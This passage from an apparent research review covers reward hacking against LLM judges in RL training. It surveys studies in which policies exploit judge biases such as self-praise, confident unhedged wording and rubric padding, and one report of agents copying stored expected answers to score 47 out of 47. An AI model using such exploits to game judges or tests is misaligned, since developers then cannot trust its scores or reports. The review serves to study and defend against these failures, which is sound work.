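Exposure predicts only which exploit takes hold first. In six runs a second exploit took hold later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once nearly all the answers in a group use the first exploit, it no longer gives any of them an advantage, so only something more effective can gain one. Training can therefore begin with the exploit that earns rewards most often and later move to one that the judge accepts more reliably.

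These results come from one small policy that the researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. They are good evidence about which trick comes to dominate when several are available, but they don't show how often a policy would develop such tricks in ordinary training.

### Biases added to a judge on purpose

Wang and colleagues, who proposed splitting a judge's score into quality, bias and noise, tested styles closer to confident presentation. They built CHERRL, a training environment in which they know the bias because they add it themselves. One judge grades each answer against a rubric on a scale from 0 to 1, and this score serves as the measure of true quality. A second judge checks the answer for one chosen feature, which earns it an extra 0.5.

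They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO to follow detailed instructions and to answer medical questions, and tested four features on each task. The "tone" feature was a friendly or reassuring closing phrase, unrelated to certainty. They dated the onset of hacking to the step where the biased score had clearly diverged from the clean one and the feature had become common among top-scoring answers.

| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Onset of hacking (step) | Odds ratio with good answers |
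|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Instructions | Friendly tone | none | – |
| Medical | Friendly tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Medical | Fixed format | none | – |

The odds ratio shows how strongly a feature was associated with real quality during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in poor ones, and a ratio below 1 means it was less common. Features with a low ratio generally took longer to emerge. Wang and colleagues suggest that the ordinary reward for quality also reinforces features that often appear in good answers, so they spread before the policy has learned anything about the bonus. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so the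 reward for quality worked against it for hundreds of steps.

Six runs are too few to establish this firmly, and a feature's initial frequency could also explain some of the pattern. Wang and colleagues suspect that rarity prevented hacking in the two remaining settings. Few models end a formatting exercise with a blessing, for instance, and a policy that never does so can't learn that doing so is rewarded. Lyu and colleagues' results also suggest this, since a trick with almost no propensity has almost no exposure, however readily the judge rewards it.

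Raising the bonus sped up onset less than one might expect. On the medical task, raising the bonus for particular words from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset from step 133 to step 70. For the fixed format, the same change moved it only from step 316 to step 262. At every bonus size, the format took about 140 steps to go from 20% of answers to 30%. Qwen3-4B produced this format only 66% of the time even when told to use it, compared with at least 95% for the other features, so the difficulty of producing the format probably slowed its spread.

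Every policy that learned to exploit a bias ended up worse at its own task than one trained without the bonus:

| Training | Instruction-following score | Medical score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| No added bias | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for fixed format | 27.3 | – |
| Bonus for friendly tone | – | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

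Self-praise took the longest to emerge and did the most harm, leaving the policy well below its starting performance on both tasks. This harm could easily have gone unnoticed on a general benchmark. On Arena-Hard, the policy trained to follow instructions with a self-praise bonus scored 10.5, slightly above the original model's 10.3. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge also gave higher scores to the self-praising style.

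A bonus of half the scale is larger than many real biases, and real judges are less consistent in their biases. CHERRL therefore shows how a policy responds to a biased judge, but provides little evidence about how strong such biases are in practice.

### What this predicts for confident wording

The results from Lyu and colleagues and from Wang and colleagues suggest that training would find this bias quickly, because policies already leave out hedges most of the time, though neither group rewarded a policy for doing so. The error rates in *Wrong with Confidence* also imply that the odds of being right are about 2.6 times as high for unhedged wording as for hedged wording, a far higher ratio than any in CHERRL. Rewarding real quality would therefore tend to reduce hedging even if the judge had no bias about tone.

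A KL penalty would do little to prevent the change. With the same bonus of 0.52 and β of 0.1, a policy that omits hedges 75.3% of the time, as in that study's wrong answers, would shift to omitting them 99.8% of the time. This shift requires only about 0.27 nats of KL divergence (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms), compared with 2.4 nats for increasing a style's frequency from 5% to 91%. GRPO would produce the shift mainly by discouraging the remaining hedges. If six of eight otherwise equal answers are confident and earn the bonus, each confident answer has an advantage of 0.54 and each hedged answer has an advantage of −1.62.

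Confident wording and self-endorsement should therefore look different during training. Self-endorsement starts out rare, so it may be absent for hundreds of steps and then spread rapidly, as it did in CHERRL. Hedges would decline from the first steps, with no sudden jump in reward like the one that made Su suspicious. Lyu and colleagues' later takeovers also suggest a possible sequence, which no experiment has tested. Once every answer sounds confident, confidence no longer distinguishes them, and the policy can gain only from something stronger, such as declaring its own answer verified.

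A policy is most often wrong on hard problems, so hedging is most warranted there. But a wrong answer that the judge accepts gets its largest GRPO advantage on those problems.

The closest direct evidence comes from a separate project with no planted trick or added bonus. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small policies on school mathematics problems against judges that had no answer key. The policies produced fluent solutions with mistakes in them, and training the policies led the judges to accept more and more of these. In one example, a judge with 7 billion parameters accepted a solution that had the correct numbers of pictures drawn by three people (5, 8 and 28) but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

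The table shows the results for the smaller policy, which began with 33% accuracy, and three judges from the same family. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers before training.

| Judge's parameters | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% | 9% |
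| 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% |

Across all 12 combinations of policy and judge, the false-positive rate typically rose 30% of the way from its starting level to 100% within about 50 steps. Step counts from different set-ups aren't strictly comparable, but this early rise fits the idea that policies quickly exploit an error they already make often. No combination raised average accuracy by more than 4 points at any stage. Training the larger policy on the correct answers instead raised its accuracy by 5.4 points, so it could have learned more from a better reward. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even from the correct answers, but its accuracy didn't collapse as it did with the weakest judges.

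Wang didn't count hedges or strengtheners, so the experiment can't show how much confident wording contributed. It does show that a policy can fool a judge without strange symbols or invented rules. How much the policies fooled a judge depended on how well it could tell right answers from wrong ones before training began. Even the 7-billion-parameter judge, the best of the three at this, ended up accepting about half of the wrong answers.

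## Why a judge's own certainty is a poor warning

A judge that consistently favors confident answers can look certain when it is wrong, whether its certainty is measured by the gap between two scores, a stated percentage, agreement with other judges, or written reasons. Its errors would do less harm if it looked uncertain about them, because developers could then ignore those verdicts or pass them to a stronger judge.

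### Score margins match raters, not the truth

A reward model's score gap can be well calibrated to raters' preferences and still mislead about which answer is correct. Suppose raters compare 1,000 held-out pairs of answers that they can't check. Each pair has one right and one wrong answer, and one of the two sounds assured. Raters pick the assured answer 70% of the time, so the fitted model's score gap implies a 70% chance that they prefer it. If the assured answer is right in half the pairs, treating that 70% as the probability that it is correct overstates the true figure by 20 percentage points.

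| Compared with | Assured answer wins | Model's prediction | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' choices | 700 pairs | 700 pairs | 0 points |
| An answer key | 500 pairs | 700 pairs | 20 points |

Suppose raters can't check the answers and are swayed only by tone, so they choose the more assured answer in 700 of 1,000 pairs. A judge that gives that answer a 70% chance of being chosen predicts their choices as well as any model can, so it passes every test on held-out preferences. If a policy trained against this judge learns to sound sure even when it is wrong, the assured answer might be right in only 300 of the 1,000 pairs. The judge's score margin would still imply 70%, and new ratings would confirm that figure because raters would still choose the assured answer 700 times.

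*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a large score margin identifies correct verdicts. The researchers accepted a Skywork reward model's verdict when its two scores differed by at least 4 points, and otherwise used the verdict of GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 OpenAI model. This combination was 2.8 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone on RewardBench, but 6.7 points less accurate on JudgeBench, which tests correctness.

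On JudgeBench, the reward model decided about 91 of the 270 pairs, and the combination got 18 fewer pairs right than GPT-6 alone. So at least 18 of the reward model's verdicts, or about 20%, were wrong, whereas a 4-point margin implies an error rate below 2%. JudgeBench pairs also differ from ordinary preference data, so the margins may not have predicted raters' choices well there either.

### Stated confidence and token probabilities

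When Tian and colleagues tested judges on JudgeBench, a judge's stated confidence, its agreement across ten repeats and its token probabilities usually all overstated its accuracy. The table gives calibration errors in percentage points for four of these judges.

| Judge | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Ten repeats | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77–85% | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 26 | 35 | 34 |
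| GPT-4.1 mini | 55–56% | 33 | 42 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | 50–51% | 39 | 47 | 45 |

GPT-4.1's stated confidence was still somewhat useful for telling right verdicts from wrong ones. It was within ten points of the maximum on 38% of pairs, and 83% of those verdicts were right, compared with 63% overall. But a developer who took the ratings at face value would expect at most 10% of these high-confidence verdicts to be wrong, and 17% were.

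Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, looked for a better signal in the judge's internal state. They trained a linear probe, a simple formula that uses that state to estimate the probability that the judge's verdict is right. They drew the training data from PPE, which has about 12,700 pairs labelled for correctness and 10,200 labelled with human preferences. The table shows calibration errors for one of their judges, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They did not train the probe on JudgeBench or RewardBench.

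| Test | Stated confidence | Ten repeats | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, correctness | 13.1 | 20.2 | 2.5 |
| JudgeBench | 14.5 | 22.4 | 7.7 |
| RewardBench | 4.5 | 4.1 | 6.7 |

The probe did worse on RewardBench because its estimates were too cautious. Judges are right more often on that benchmark, so their usual high confidence happened to match their accuracy.

Calibrated confidence doesn't necessarily separate right verdicts from wrong ones. Researchers measure separation by how often a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 50% being chance. For the same Llama judge on JudgeBench, token probability scored 51%, while stated confidence and the probe both scored 58%. The probe had halved the calibration error mostly by giving lower confidence, not by identifying wrong verdicts. Across seven judges, token probability scored between 44%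 and 64%, and the probe between 52% and 71%.

What a probe predicts also depends on its labels. On the human preference pairs, Radharapu and colleagues counted a verdict as correct if it matched the rater's choice, so a low calibration error on those pairs shows only that the probe can predict agreement with raters.

Training can make a judge more certain while the answers get worse. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) asked a judge whether each answer was correct and based the reward on its probability of replying "Yes". The policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, also served as the judge. The policy's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward, and so the judge's certainty, kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion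 is that this is the correct answer". Accuracy also peaked and then declined with two separate judges that did not change during training, so the policy's judging of its own answers can't fully explain the decline.

### Correcting confidence on a new subject

Developers can correct overstated confidence with a formula fitted to verdicts they have checked. Temperature scaling converts a probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), divides the log-odds by a constant T, and converts the result back to a probability. With T = 2, 95% becomes 81%. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another.

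Neither method changes the order of the answers, as long as the multiplier is positive. If a judge gives a confident wrong answer a 95% chance of being correct and a hedged right answer 70%, temperature scaling with T = 2 lowers these to 81% and 60%, so the wrong answer still ranks higher.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* tests whether such corrections carry over to other domains. Across eight domains, including mathematics, code and reading comprehension, thirteen judges stated the probability that an answer was correct. The researchers fitted each correction in one domain and tested it in another, for 1,176 transfers in total. The table covers the main set of 448, which used eight small judges.

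| Correction | Fitted on | Calibration error (points) | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 39 | – |
| Temperature | 24 answers from another domain | 28 | 13% |
| Temperature | 16 answers from the new domain | 25 | 9% |
| Platt | 24 answers from another domain | 37 | 34% |
| Platt | 16 answers from the new domain | 26 | 12% |

The last column gives the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). The uncorrected judges averaged 0.41, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time.

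More capable judges started with better probabilities but gained less from a correction fitted on another domain. For four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted on one domain made the probabilities worse in 55% of transfers to another. Each domain had only 40 questions, so the results of single transfers are noisy. Still, fitting the correction with labels from the new domain worked better, and this was also true for answers from a second model.

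Li and colleagues found a similar problem with JEV, a commercial judge that returns a verdict and probabilities but no text. The best temperature raised JEV's confidence on RewardBench (0.65) and sharply lowered it on a test of made-up facts (4.45). They fitted a separate temperature for each of three benchmarks, but on new items from the same benchmarks, the probabilities improved on one and got worse on the other two.

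*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* also contains a short proof that unlabelled answers can't replace checked ones. Suppose a judge states the same confidence for every answer in a new domain. It might be right on 25% of them or on 75%, and without labels the two cases look identical. Any correction made without labels must give the same confidence in both cases, so it will be off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

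### Repeated grading measures noise

Grading the same answer several times shows how much the verdict varies by chance, but not whether the judge is biased. Averaging n independent gradings divides the variance of the noise by n and leaves the bias unchanged.

A majority vote can even make an error more likely. If a judge accepts a particular wrong answer 90% of the time, the majority of nine gradings will accept it 99.9% of the time. Voting reduces only the errors that the judge makes less than half the time. If the judge accepts the wrong answer 30% of the time, the majority will accept it about 10% of the time.

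Many of the errors in Tian and colleagues' tests appear to recur when the judgment is repeated. Across ten repeats, GPT-4.1's majority verdict was correct 63% of the time, and its calibration error of 35 points implies that, on average, about 98% of its verdicts agreed with the majority. Su's repeat gradings were just as stable, and Kenton and colleagues' policy fooled a judge that voted eight times on every solution.

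Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, that when developers use judges to rank models and have no trusted scores to compare with, they usually account for chance variation but not for uncertainty about the judge's quality. In the paper's experiments, rankings based only on judges were robust on many datasets, but not all.

Developers can learn more by showing the judge the two answers in the opposite order, because this changes the judge's input. When Li and colleagues reversed 1,850 pairs, JEV changed its verdict on 95, and its original confidence had been below 90% on 92 of them. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, about half of the changed verdicts had confidence of at least 90%. Reversal can expose a preference for whichever answer comes first, but not a preference for a confident tone, because changing the order doesn't change the tone.

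### Why judges in an ensemble share errors

An ensemble combines the scores of several judges, so that an answer can't win by fooling only one of them. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) reviews the early evidence for this defence. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) and *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) both found that ensembles often reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that a policy could still exploit errors that every member shared. Ensembles worked better when their members already differed before learning from preferences.

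Theory also supports averaging reward models. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a proxy reward is close enough to the true reward, the gains from training on the proxy carry over to the true reward, and it uses this result to explain why averaging helps. But a preference that all the models share keeps their average away from the true reward, however many models there are.

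Models trained on the same labels will share the raters' preferences. Suppose five reward models each learn from a different random sample of choices by raters who can check 60% of pairs. Each will give assurance a weight near the 0.52 calculated earlier. Their random errors will differ, but all five will add about the same bonus to a confident answer.

Afrin and Shihab show what this does to disagreement, the usual warning sign in an ensemble. In their simplest model, each judge's error is a shared part c plus an individual part u, all independent of one another. For J judges:

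variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) / J

Adding judges reduces only the error they don't share, and their disagreement doesn't reflect the error they do share. If half of each judge's error variance is shared, five judges are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, twenty are equivalent to 1.9, and no number is equivalent to more than two.

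They also prove that the scores alone can't reveal the error that all the judges share. Suppose five judges all give the confident Everest answer 2.0 points and the hedged one 1.2. The confident answer could really be 0.8 points better, or it could be worse and all five judges could be overrating it equally. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence, such as an answer key, or an assumption about how the judges err.

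Selecting the highest-scoring answer makes the overstatement worse. If a developer keeps the top-scoring of K answers and the errors are normally distributed, the ensemble's mean score overstates the winner's quality by at most √(2v × ln K) on average, apart from a constant offset for the prompt, where v is the variance of the mean score's error. Going from 10 answers to 100 raises this limit by 41%. If the judges share a large error, v stays high even in a big ensemble.

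Rentschler and Roberts also trained a policy with an ensemble, averaging the reward over four judges: the policy itself and three fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward rose more smoothly than with one judge, but accuracy again collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had found formulaic solutions that most of the judges endorsed, even though the judges came from different developers. This was one ensemble of fairly small models, so the result doesn't show that stronger or more varied judges would fail the same way.

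Stronger judges can also all be overconfident on the same task. Li and colleagues had JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 check 200 general responses for made-up facts without reference text. The judges matched human labels on 54% to 56% of the responses, barely better than chance, but their average confidence was between 91% and 96%.

Combining different judges can still improve verdicts on a fixed set of answers. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, a majority vote across models was right on 80% of JudgeBench pairs. When Qwen3-235B also read the other judges' explanations and made the final decision, accuracy rose to 86%. GPT-4o reached only 50% in the same role, because it wrongly overruled the majority 112 times and rightly overruled it 6 times.

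### Written explanations

A judge's written reasons might seem more useful than a number, because a person can check whether they make sense. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether confident wording changes a judge's reasons as well as its verdicts. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared pairs of summaries. In most experiments, the two summaries were paraphrases by the same model, so neither was better. The researchers then rewrote one to sound more assertive without changing its facts.

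They tried three ways of instructing the judge. The ranges in the table cover the five models.

| Instructions to the judge | Shift in verdicts towards the assertive summary | Explanations that echoed the confident tone |
|---|---|---|
| Give a verdict and a short explanation | 4–11 points | 48–67% |
| Consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency first | 8–14 points | 50–70% |
| Write down quoted evidence, then score from it | 0–2 points | 18–26% |

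Tapwal and colleagues designed the test to see whether judges would reward certainty and call it precision. If a judge calls a summary more precise, a reader can't tell from the explanation that tone caused the verdict.

Working through the criteria made the judge's bias towards an assertive tone worse. Tapwal and colleagues think this tone earned extra credit under criteria such as fluency. An explanation organised by criteria may therefore look more careful even though tone had more influence on the verdict.

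The judge that had to quote evidence first was much steadier. When it saw no labels, it declared a tie on 82% to 94% of equivalent pairs. Those ties were correct, but the experiment doesn't show whether this judge would still recognise a better summary.

In another test, the judges assessed the same summaries twice, first with false labels identifying which summary a language model had written, and then with the true labels. The judges with the first two sets of instructions changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts, while those that quoted evidence first changed 5% to 22%.

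The study tested only small judges on one task and reports no confidence intervals. Software labeled each explanation as echoing the tone or not, so those percentages are more useful for comparing the instructions than as exact rates.

### Sorting verdicts in a familiar domain

A judge's confidence can still help developers decide which verdicts to trust on a task where they have tested it. On the main benchmarks Li and colleagues used, JEV was right on 97.8% of items where it gave its verdict a probability of 100%, and on 55.1% where the probability was below 60%. The table shows how often a right verdict had higher confidence than a wrong one.

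| Task | Right verdict had higher confidence |
|---|---|
| RewardBench | 88% |
| RM-Bench, both answers in the same style | 84% |
| Answers checked against supplied evidence | 83% |
| RM-Bench, wrong answer more elaborately written | 76% |
| JudgeBench | 73% |
| General responses without a reference | 50% |

Even imperfect sorting can save money. Li and colleagues accepted JEV's verdict when its confidence was at least 90% and otherwise used GPT-6's. On 1,610 new pairs, this was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. The right threshold varied widely, though. To stay within half a point of GPT-6, they could accept every JEV verdict on RewardBench but had to send 90% of JudgeBench pairs to GPT-6. In a later test on two new sources of questions, they set each source's threshold with 100 labelled pairs and matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but had to send it 74% of the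 pairs.

Some methods are designed to guarantee a minimum rate of agreement between the judge and people. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* points out that an earlier guarantee of this sort assumes that disagreement becomes less likely as the judge's confidence rises, which isn't always true. Even a valid guarantee would not ensure that the judge is correct where people can't check the answer.

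JEV's confidence was less reliable when the worse answer was the more elaborate one, and reward hacking tends to produce answers of this kind. RM-Bench presents the same answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. When the worse answer was more elaborate, 7.9% of the verdicts JEV gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborate.

Li and colleagues used fixed answers, but a policy in training can learn to produce answers that a judge confidently gets wrong. A threshold that works before training may therefore stop working, as it did for even the best judge in Wang's mathematics runs.

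## Which outside checks miss the problem and which catch it

A judge's own certainty is a poor warning, so developers have to test the judge against something else. They usually measure its accuracy on a fixed set of labeled answers. This can miss a preference for confident style almost entirely, because few answers have that style until training makes it common. Tests on fresh or deliberately altered answers are better at catching the preference, but most of them need labels or careful checking by people.

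### Held-out accuracy when answer styles shift

Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, and a judge accepts:

- 95% of correct answers
- 5% of ordinary wrong answers
- 60% of wrong answers in an assured style

During training, the policy gets no more accurate, but more of its wrong answers take on the assured style. The judge never changes.

| Wrong answers in the assured style | Answers the judge accepts | Accepted answers that are correct | Judge's accuracy |
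|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 51% | 94% | 94% |
| 10% | 53% | 90% | 92% |
| 50% | 64% | 75% | 81% |
| 90% | 75% | 64% | 70% |

A test made before training matches the first row, with only about 10 confident but wrong answers among 1,000 labeled ones. A judge that treated those 10 like any other wrong answers would score 95.0%, while this judge scores about 94.5%. Chance typically moves a score on 1,000 answers by 0.7 points, so the difference of about 0.5 points is too small for the test to detect.

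The acceptance rate doesn't distinguish reward hacking from real improvement either. It rises from 51% to 75%, but it would also reach 75% if the policy's accuracy had improved to 77% and its style had stayed the same.

Retesting the judge on the policy's latest answers exposes the problem with little effort. Of 100 answers, about 50 are wrong, and the judge accepts about 3 of those before training and 27 after. However, someone has to label the new answers, and developers have to repeat the test as the policy changes. An exposure audit like Lyu and colleagues' can give them earlier warning because it accounts for how often the policy produces each style.

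*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measured a similar decline in real training runs. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, with one of two OpenAI models as the training judge, checking answers against rubrics. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as a reference panel. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria the training judge had newly counted as met and calculated what share of them all three panel members rejected.

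| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The panel eventually rejected nearly two-thirds of GPT-4o-mini's new credits, which no one could have predicted from the 82.9% agreement. Verdicts that have just changed probably include many borderline ones, so these rejection rates are not ordinary error rates, and their trend is more informative than their level. On HealthBench, a separate benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

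Agreement before training did at least identify the better of these two judges, whereas in Liu and colleagues' experiments it largely failed to identify the better judge. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that the accuracy of a model watching for reward hacking, measured before training, poorly predicted how well it would keep performing during training. They also found that random errors did less harm than systematic ones.

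Some benchmarks also allow a judge to score above chance on style alone. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built simple predictors that used only surface features, such as length, punctuation and short strings of letters. Given both answers in a pair, the predictors picked the labeled winner in 62.4% of RewardBench pairs and matched 67.4% of human votes in MT-Bench. On RM-Bench, which presents its answers in several styles, their accuracy was only 54.7%. The researchers fitted the predictors to each benchmark separately, so a judge wouldn't necessarily have learned the same patterns. Still, a judge's accuracy on these benchmarks depends partly on whether its style preferences match the labels.

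### A judge tuned on 15 examples

Developers often improve an LLM judge by rewriting its prompt until its scores match human ones on a small set of examples. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes doing this with a judge that rated code quality from 1 to 5. After tuning on 15 code directories that senior engineers had scored, the judge exactly matched the engineers' scores 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 directories, the same prompt matched only 51.9% of the scores.

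If the 54 examples include the original 15, the judge matched 12 of those and 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Overfitting to the small set probably explains much of the drop, but the source of the labels also changed. Only the original 15 have human scores. Another model scored the other 39, after Wahi tuned it to come within 0.3 points of the engineers on average, so some of the mismatches could be that model's mistakes. The original set is also very small. Even if the judge had not been tuned on it, 12 matches out of 15 would be compatible with a true match rate anywhere from about 52% to 96%.

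Rewriting the rubric didn't help on the full set. The judge matched 46.3% of scores with the first version and between 42.6% and 46.3% with four revisions. Agreement reached 51.9% only when Wahi required the judge to write its reasons before its score. The judge also overrated tidy code. It praised the conventional naming in a service that would run out of memory under sustained load and gave the service 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1.

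### When a second judge helps

A second judge can expose a flaw in the first only if it doesn't share that flaw. In one of Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the three panel models chose the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the original model's on 78.4% when they compared the answers without it.

The training judge in this run was GPT-OSS-120B, the more accurate of the two, so mistakes in applying the rubric weren't the main cause. When the panel judged without the rubric, it rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness on a 1-to-7 scale, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

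This probably happened because of what the rubrics rewarded. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that an answer could meet by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only about 9% to criteria that ruled something out or checked whether claims were true. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could be misleading or overconfident. During training, the answers grew much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

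No human ratings show which set of verdicts was right. LLM judges often favor long answers, but without the rubric these judges favored the shorter ones, so that bias can't explain the result. Asking them to rate conciseness may have made them harsher on length, though that wouldn't directly explain the lower marks for correctness. A second judge using the same rubric would have missed the problem, even if it applied every criterion perfectly.

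Checking with a reward model trained on separate data can also help. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), one reward model preferred answers containing the word "AI" in 76.9% of pairs with otherwise similar content, while four reward models from other projects more often preferred the version without it. A bias against hedges is harder to catch this way. All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested had it, so using one to check another would have done little good.

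A more capable judge makes fewer errors, but they may be of the same kinds. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly identical. Of all the wrong credits, 36% were for answers that met only part of a criterion, 35% were for something the answer had implied or left out, and 29% were for a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim. The researchers suspect that these are general weaknesses of grading by rubric. But both judges came from OpenAI, so a judge from another developer might have failed differently.

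### Checking against reference answers

Comparing accepted answers with reference answers is the most direct check, since a reference doesn't change with the policy's style. It requires references that are right, that the policy can't see, and a sensible way of deciding whether an answer matches. Wahi reports a failure of each requirement in systems for reviewing contracts:

- A data-processing error turned some labels around, so that clauses the human reviewers had marked as violations counted as acceptable. An automated optimizer then deleted correct tax rules from the reviewing agent's prompt, because this improved agreement with the wrong labels.
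- Agents found stored results from earlier tests and copied the expected answers, scoring 47 out of 47. Without access to the files, the same system scored 68.1%.
- A matching rule required a large overlap between the words of an answer and those of the reference passage. It rejected correct answers that quoted only the important sentence.

One test case exposed the copying because its reference answer absurdly treated a full stop as a serious violation. No honest agent could pass that case, but the copying agents did. Wahi now plants such cases and investigates any perfect score.

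A learned judge can match answers more flexibly than a word count, but a policy can still fool it, as Su's run showed.

### How to build a content-preserving rewrite

A rewrite can show how style affects a judge only if the two versions really make the same claims. Chen and colleagues developed a careful procedure for checking this, using sentences from scientific articles together with the evidence for them:

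1. A model from one family makes a single specified change, such as adding a heading, and keeps the length within 10% of the original.
2. A model from a second family checks that the facts and the scope of the claim are the same, that neither sentence mentions its source, and that both have a similar tone.
3. Three people decide whether either sentence claims more than the evidence supports, without knowing which is the original. The researchers drop any type of change on which pairs of annotators agree less than 75% of the time, and any single rewrite that most annotators think has changed the claim.
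4. The judge being tested comes from a third family, so no model grades its own rewrites.

Of the 98 rewrites that changed formatting, clause order or formality, 96 passed. The researchers discarded all 92 rewrites that expanded the wording or added an explanation, because annotators disagreed too often about whether the claim had changed.

The model making the changes also kept adding phrases such as "as is well known" and "in practice", which assert something about the evidence even though they look like padding. In 67% of one batch of 46 longer versions, most annotators thought the claim had changed. Three rounds of better instructions didn't stop this. A simple program that rejected any rewrite containing a listed phrase cut that share to 11%.

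Hedges need separate treatment. Chen and colleagues first planned to count an added hedge as a harmless change, then realized that it alters the claim. "The drug reduces pain" is a stronger claim than "The drug may reduce pain." Whether this matters depends on the judge's task. If the judge only has to decide whether an answer names the right capital city, adding "I think" shouldn't affect the verdict. But if it has to decide whether a claim goes beyond the evidence, removing "may" can turn a fair statement into an overstatement.

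Testing a judge with harmless changes alone is also not enough, because a judge that gave every answer the same verdict would pass. Chen and colleagues therefore added changes that should alter the verdict, in which a claim goes further than its evidence. They tested seven judges, setting each one's threshold so that it kept its verdict on at least 90% of the harmless changes.

| Change | Should the verdict change? | How often it did |
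|---|---|---|
| Different formatting | no | 2.9% |
| More formal wording | no | 5.3% |
| Clauses in a different order | no | 8.4% |
| "Some" becomes "all", or similar | yes | 44.5% |
| A stated condition removed | yes | 37.9% |
| "Substantially" or similar added | yes | 23.5% |
| A hedge removed | yes | 21.0% |

The seven judges missed nearly four out of five unwarranted hedge removals, the kind of edit that training tends to encourage. A more sensitive threshold would catch more of them but also flag more harmless edits. Most of the judges were small or inexpensive models. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict on 56% of all the edits that should have mattered.

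A learned judge can do well on unaltered answers and still be easily biased. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports accuracy on unaltered answers separately from susceptibility to 12 biases. One of Skywork's reward models got 83% of unaltered pairs right but was highly susceptible to several of the biases.

When nobody can check every rewrite, *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) reduces the problem by rewriting twice. Suppose a hedged answer scores 1.2 and a model's confident rewrite of it scores 2.2. Some of that 1.0-point gain may come from grammar or facts that the model also corrected. If the model then rewrites the confident version as a hedged one, and the new version scores 1.5, both rewrites include the same corrections. The 0.7-point gap between them is a better estimate of the effect of confidence. The same method would have helped with Su's reformatting test.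 Turning GPT-4o's formatted answers back into plain text would mostly have kept any corrections it had made, so comparing the two rewrites would have isolated the effect of formatting.

### Automated searches for biases

Rewrites test only the biases that someone has thought of. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, automated the search for others. Their method starts with seven known biases and repeats four steps up to four times:

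1. A large model rewrites the wrong answer in each of a set of labeled pairs, so that it appeals to one of the known biases.
2. The judge picks an answer and explains its choice. When it picks the wrong one, the researchers ask it to explain its reasoning further.
3. The large model reads these explanations, names possible new biases and merges any that overlap.
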